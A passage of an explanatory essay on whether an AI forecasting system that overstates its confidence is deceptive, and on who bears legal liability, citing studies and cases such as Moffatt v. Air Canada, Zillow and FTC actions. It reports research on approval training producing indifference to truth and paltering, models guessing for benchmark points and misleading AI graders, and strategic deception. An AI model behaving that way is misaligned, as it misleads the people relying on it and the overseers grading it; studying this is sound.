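The middle row is closest to forecasting, since a forecaster doesn't know what will happen. Training had taught the model to give good news when it didn't know the answer.

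Liang and colleagues also estimated the models' internal beliefs from the probabilities they assigned to the possible answers to a multiple-choice question. They found that training mostly made the models less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it. They measured this as 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between a model's internal beliefs and its yes-or-no claims. A score of 0 means that the claims perfectly follow or perfectly reverse the beliefs, and a score of 1 means that the two are uncorrelated. Training raised the score by about 0.29. They call the result bullshit, in Frankfurt's sense of indifference to the truth.

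This measure detects indifference better than exaggeration. If someone adapted it to numerical forecasts, a system that always stated ten points more than its internal estimate would score 0, the best possible result, because its statements would still rise and fall with its estimates. To find out whether E exaggerates, researchers would have to measure how far its statements are from its estimates, as well as the correlation between them.

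### Confidence that training rewards

Overconfidence can also come from ordinary tests of knowledge. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers train models to do well on tests that reward guessing. These tests usually give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is always better. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined worked this way.

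They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than some threshold *t* confident, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is more than 0 exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should say that it doesn't know. With a threshold of 0.95, a mistake would cost 19 points.

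The argument applies to forecasting only under some kinds of scoring. If the developers scored E on whether it favored the outcome that happened, forecasts of 70% and 95% would get the same score and nothing would discourage the higher figure, whereas the Brier score would discourage it.

Kalai and colleagues explain why a system might be overconfident without being functionally deceptive. Systems keep guessing on benchmarks because correct guesses earn points, not because guessing fools the grader. But some of these benchmarks use a language model as the grader, and it may accept a wrong answer that sounds right. Training on those scores would reward some answers for misleading the grader.

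Training for approval creates this problem more often. A client who rates E's forecast in March can't know whether the bridge will open by June, so the rating depends on how the forecast sounds. As with D, E is functionally deceptive if clients prefer "95%" because it misleads them about how much E knows, but not if they would rate the forecast just as highly after seeing E's record.

The shopping experiment looks more like the first case. Customers wanted the cheapest product to have the feature, and a false claim could please them only if they believed it. After training, more than 80% of the answers got the top rating. But paltering (misleading people with true statements) became more common and did almost twice as much harm to customers' decisions. Developers could check whether E has the same problem by collecting ratings after the outcomes are known. If training on those ratings made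 E less confident, its earlier confidence had probably depended on raters not knowing the outcomes.

### What people think of lying robots

Ordinary speakers seem willing to apply words like "lie" and "deceive" to machines. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, compared 399 participants' judgments of robots and humans who say something untrue. Participants were willing to attribute an intention to deceive to a robot, and they were about as ready to call its statement a lie, and to blame it, as when the speaker was human.

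People also call robots deceptive for behavior other than lying. In an experiment reported in Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*, 498 people each read about a robot that lied, one that hid an ability, or one that seemed to have an ability it lacked. They rated hiding an ability as the most deceptive. Researchers disagree about robots that display emotions they don't have, according to *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*. Some think these displays leave users open to manipulation, while others see no deception if the design gives users the right expectations. A confident tone from E raises the same issue, since it suggests a certainty that E may not have.

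Kneer's results show that the words make sense to people when applied to robots, but they don't show that robots have the intentions people attribute to them. The results still matter for E's clients because, if people treat a machine's statement as they would a person's, they may also take E's "95%" as an assurance from someone who has looked into the matter.

### Broad and narrow definitions

Whether E counts as deceptive depends on both the definition of deception and the cause of E's overconfidence. The table uses Chen and colleagues' formal definition, which compares the client's belief with E's.

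| Why E states 95% | Shi and colleagues | Park and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Sahbane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers rewarded accuracy, but E is poorly calibrated | Behavioral deception | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |
| Training for approval raised both E's internal estimate and its stated one | Behavioral deception | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |
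| Training for approval raised only the stated figure, as a fixed habit | Behavioral deception | Deceptive | Deceptive, if E benefits | Not deceptive |
| E states 95% to get the client to sign, without believing it | Strategic deception | Deceptive | Deceptive, if E benefits | Deceptive |

The argument for a broad definition is that the clients suffer the same harm in every row. Park and colleagues argue that what matters for reducing risk is whether a system behaves in ways we would call deceptive in a person. A broad definition also lets regulators act on a record like E's without first determining what E believes.

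However, we already have the word "misleading" for forecasts that leave clients with inaccurate credences. Shi and colleagues' definition adds little to that word because it counts every systematic error as deceptive. Park and colleagues' definition is more useful because it distinguishes a system that fails to find the truth from one whose training rewarded something other than truth.

The case for a narrower definition is that behavioral and strategic deception need different remedies. Shi and colleagues recommend better training signals and calibration for behavioral deception. For strategic deception, they recommend limiting the system's objectives and its awareness of its situation, and watching for signs that its goals have diverged from its developers' goals. Telling a model to be honest may help a little. When Ren and colleagues tried this with two older Llama models, the models'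 honesty scores rose by only 12 and 9 percentage points.

The cause of a gap between confidence and accuracy affects how developers can correct it. If E gives everyone a forecast of 95% when the true chance is 70%, the developers can subtract 25 points and the forecasts will be right. Suppose instead that E gives 95% to the half of its clients who hope the bridge will open, and 70% to the rest. The average error is 12.5 points. Subtracting that from every forecast would give the hopeful clients 82.5%, which is still too high, and the others 57.5%, which is too low. The developers can't fix these forecasts until they find out that E's confidence depends on what the client wants to hear.

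## Who is responsible for an AI system's overconfident forecast

Suppose a client leases a shop near the bridge because a property consultant said there was a 95% chance the bridge would open by June, and it stays shut. E had printed "95%", and the company that sells E had advertised it as "95% accurate". The company's claim is about E's accuracy, while E's and the consultant's figures are both about whether the bridge would open. The consultant's statement also suggests that a professional found the figure worth repeating.

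The client can sue the company or the consultant but not the AI system, because software isn't a legal person and has no money to pay damages. So whether or not the system has beliefs, courts ask what the company and the consultant knew and how careful they were.

### The chatbot that misstated a refund policy

Air Canada once tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot told a customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that people who had already traveled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights and applied, but the airline's policy ruled out claims after travel.

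In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives said, including the chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the website.

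Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal, but any other rule would let companies avoid liability for careless statements by having software make them. The decision is less help to a client who relied on a forecast, because Air Canada could have checked its chatbot's answer against its own policy, but nobody could have looked up whether the bridge would open. E's client would have to show some other carelessness, such as a failure to test E before selling it.

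### Estimates labeled as estimates

The property website Zillow publishes "Zestimates", which estimate the value of about 100 million American properties. An algorithm calculates them from public data, such as the number of rooms and recent sales nearby, without anyone inspecting the building. A Zestimate concerns a property's present value, so it isn't quite a forecast, but Zillow checks it much like one, by comparing it with the price of a later sale. When homeowners sued the company, it was reporting a median error below 6%, though about 15% of Zestimates missed the sale price by more than 20%.

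One of those homeowners, Vipul Patel, was asking $1.495 million and complained that a Zestimate of $1,333,350, about 11% lower, had scared buyers away. Zillow refused to raise or remove the estimates, and the owners sued under Illinois laws against deceptive business practices. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them in 2019. Judge Frank Easterbrook held that Zestimates are opinions, not statements of fact, and that Zillow had clearly labeled them as estimates. Zillow's income from selling ads to real estate brokers did not change his conclusion.

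The law professor Eric Goldman writes in *Another Failed Legal Challenge to Zillow's Zestimate* that a fraud claim over a Zestimate failed in New Jersey the same year, partly for the same reason. He compares reading Zestimates to visiting an astrologer, but adds that Zillow could perhaps do more to explain their weaknesses.

Easterbrook also thought that changing estimates on request would make them worse. Suppose two houses are each worth $500,000, and Zillow puts one at $450,000 and the other at $550,000. Only the first owner will complain. If Zillow removes the low estimate, the average error rises from zero to $50,000, and buyers are worse off.

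This argument excuses a company for refusing to alter individual estimates, but not for leaving a consistent error in all of them. If E's seller changed every "95%" to "70%", the forecasts would become more accurate.

Different facts could have strengthened the owners' case. If Zillow had said that an appraiser visited every house, or that its median error was 1%, it would have misstated a fact. If it had secretly raised Zestimates for brokers who bought advertisements, calling them estimates would not have disclosed that. The owners were also the wrong people to bring part of the case because they weren't buying property. A buyer who overpaid because of an inflated Zestimate would have had a better complaint.

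### Claims about accuracy

When a company states how accurate its software is, others can test the claim. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that Workado's claim was false, misleading or unsupported, because independent testing had found the tool to be 53% accurate on general-purpose content.

According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the developers had trained or adjusted the underlying model to classify only academic writing, while customers mostly submitted marketing text. The same document describes the 53% as the result for AI-written text. If so, the comparison with a coin toss may be unfair. A detector that identified 53% of AI text and never labeled human text as AI would be right about 77% of the time on an even mix of the two, which is still far below 98%.

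Workado settled with the FTC, whose final order forbids the company from advertising how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes the claim. The FTC did not have to show that Workado knew its accuracy figure was wrong, because the agency's test for deception doesn't require intent.

In 2024 Texas settled a similar dispute with Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. Healthcare Dive reports that the company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general called its figures "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it believed it had stated the rate accurately. It paid no fine, but agreed to disclose how it defines and calculates any such figure it uses in marketing.

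Reviewers would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. Pieces had an AI examine a random sample of summaries and send suspicious ones to a physician. Any error the AI missed would never reach the physician, so the measured rate would be too low. Pieces pointed out that the industry has no standard way of classifying these errors, so the definition used matters as much as the rate.

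Workado's product classifies existing text and Pieces's summarizes patient records, so neither forecasts events. But forecasting companies advertise their accuracy too, and their figures are easier to misread. Astral Codex Ten points out that the percentage of questions a forecaster gets right means little unless you know how hard they were. Suppose E answers 80 easy questions correctly, then says "95%" on 20 hard ones and gets 14 right. Its seller could truthfully advertise "94% accurate". A client who took this as support for the bridge forecast would still be misled, and the FTC could call the advertisement deceptive if reasonable clients would read it that way.

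### Investors and traders

Zillow's algorithm led to a second lawsuit, which has gone much better for the plaintiffs. In 2018 the company began buying houses to renovate and resell, and it told investors that its pricing models gave it an advantage. According to court rulings attached to Zillow Group's (2026) petition to the US Supreme Court, the investors allege that managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7% in 2021 because Zillow was buying too few houses. They allege that purchases then more than doubled in a quarter, and that Zillow credited better pricing models and strong demand. In November 2021 Zillow closed the business, saying it could not predict prices "to a level of accuracy that makes this a safe business".

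In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2022), a federal court in Seattle allowed most of the investors' claims to proceed. It dismissed the claim over an executive's remark that some improvements were "durable", because the remark was a prediction and the investors hadn't shown he knew it was false. The other statements included claims about the present or past, and the court held that adding words like "we expect" didn't turn them into predictions. According to Midpage's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc*, the court also found enough in the complaint to suggest guilty knowledge, partly because of what former employees said.

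In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to stop the case from continuing as a class action, according to KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*. Zillow denies fraud, and no court has decided whether it misled anyone. If the allegations are true, people were changing the model's numbers while the company praised the model. A seller who raised E's forecasts from 70% to 95% to please clients would be in A's position.

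Investors are suing the lending company Upstart over software that forecasts whether borrowers will repay. They allege that the company overstated the accuracy of its "Model 22", which it introduced in May 2025. According to The D&O Diary's *Lending Platform Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026), they say the model overreacted to bad economic news, which would mean its forecasts of repayment were too pessimistic. The investors have yet to prove these claims.

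Such suits are becoming more common. Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026) reports that one research firm counted 15 AI-related investor class actions in the first half of 2026, almost as many as in all of 2025. Alston & Bird (2025), a law firm, examined nine rulings on motions to dismiss suits filed between 2023 and mid-2025, and the court threw out some or all of the claims in every one.

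Regulators have also acted against people selling AI predictions to traders, but mostly where they suspect there was no working product. In September 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Cryptoaiml, a business that had advertised "AI-generated trading signals" with 98% accuracy. Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) reports the SEC's allegation that the business never traded at all. A Colorado case closer to E's involves a radiologist accused of raising about $5.2 million for an AI trading program that was untested and lost money nearly every month (Perera, *Colo. Says Radiologist's AI Fund Was A Ponzi-Like Scheme*, 2026).

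As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on whether the seller of a working AI forecasting system is liable for its poor calibration. The question may soon arise in practice. The co-founder of Mantic, a forecasting company, said in an AFP report carried by The Straits Times that customers already use its forecasts when making trading decisions.

### When a disclaimer helps

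Forecasting companies can answer a complaint about a single miss by pointing out that they sell probabilities, not guarantees. That doesn't answer a client who complains that forecasts given as 95% likely came true only 70% of the time. A warning that "forecasts may be wrong" doesn't answer this client either, because a 95% forecast already allows for one failure in twenty. To correct the false impression, the warning has to give the client some idea of how often such forecasts fail.

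Zillow did more than this in its notices by telling users that nobody had inspected the property, which corrected a belief they might otherwise have had about the basis for the number. The closest equivalent for E would be to print its 70% record beside each forecast, as D could.

Where the notice appears also matters. The chatbot's answer to Moffatt linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but didn't produce them, so the tribunal didn't decide whether a clause limiting liability would have protected it. Such a clause may affect who pays, but it doesn't make a client's credence more accurate.

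A warning can mislead if it describes a known problem as only a possibility. In the investors' suit, the court thought Zillow's standard warnings might not protect the company, because the investors alleged that the risks had already materialized. By the same reasoning, a seller who knows that E is overconfident shouldn't write that E's forecasts "may be overconfident", because a client would take that to mean the seller hadn't found a problem.

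Clients may also give a machine's number too much weight. Scott Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten that people who distrust a human's "11%" as falsely precise will accept the same figure from an AI, because they have learned from science fiction to expect such precision. If he is right, a warning adequate for a human forecaster may be too weak for E.

### What a seller learns from its own records

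E's seller may believe the forecasts at first. But forecasting companies have good reasons to track results, and the seller eventually learns from them how often E's "95%" forecasts are right.

Suppose the seller begins, like the cautious client in D's case, with a 5% suspicion that E's 95% forecasts come true only 70% of the time. After three misses in ten independent forecasts, Bayes' rule raises the suspicion to 57%. After six in twenty, it is about 97%. The law of fraud covers recklessness as well as knowledge, so it doesn't matter that there is no exact moment at which the seller starts to know. A seller who sees three misses in ten and keeps advertising without looking further is disregarding a substantial risk that the 95% figure is wrong.

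Once the evidence is strong, the rules already described support a fraud claim. Under the reasoning in Moffatt's case, a forecast that E gives to customers is also the seller's statement. An unqualified "95%" implies some basis for expecting such events to happen about 95% of the time, and the seller now knows that there is none. Section 526 of the *Restatement* treats a misrepresentation as fraudulent when the speaker knows that they lack the basis it implies. The client must still prove the other parts of the claim, including justified reliance and a loss. E's forecasts are no less accurate than they were on the first day, but the seller was honestly mistaken about them then and now knows that they are overconfident.

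The seller could reply that E's overall record doesn't prove that the forecast for this bridge was too high, since E's misses may all have been about tunnels. That is a good defense if the seller checked and found the bridge forecasts reliable. Without such a check, the seller has no more reason to trust this forecast than the others.

A large company could also argue that the employees who made the claims didn't know about the forecasting errors. If an analyst sees the errors but the head of marketing writes the advertisement without knowing about them, a court following Judge Posner's reasoning about the clerk and the chief executive couldn't combine their states of mind. This argument is weaker if the analyst reported the problem and someone who approved the advertisement ignored it.

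If knowledge creates liability, sellers might prefer not to keep records. Lord Herschell's rule about people who shut their eyes to the facts removes some of the advantage of not keeping them, though a client would have to show that the seller avoided looking on purpose. Rules that don't require intent remove more of that advantage, because a seller who never tested E has no evidence to offer in its defense. The table assumes that the seller wants clients to rely on the forecasts, and that one client does so and loses money.

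| The seller's position | Fraud | Negligence | FTC rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never tested E but believes the forecasts | Not fraud, unless the seller deliberately avoided the facts | Probably liable | Deceptive |
| Has seen three misses in ten and looked no further | Possibly fraud, through recklessness | Probably liable | Deceptive |
| Has seen six misses in twenty and changed nothing | Probably fraud | Liable | Deceptive |
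| Prints the 70% record beside each forecast | Not fraud | Probably not liable | Probably not deceptive |

The consultant usually knows less than the seller. A consultant who says "E puts it at 95%, but I haven't checked its record" has told the client where the number came from and how far to trust it. Saying "I put it at 95%" implies a professional judgment, and the consultant could, like Esso, be liable for negligence if they had only typed a question into E. It would be fraud if the consultant knew that clients expected more than that, or had seen E's record and didn't disclose it.
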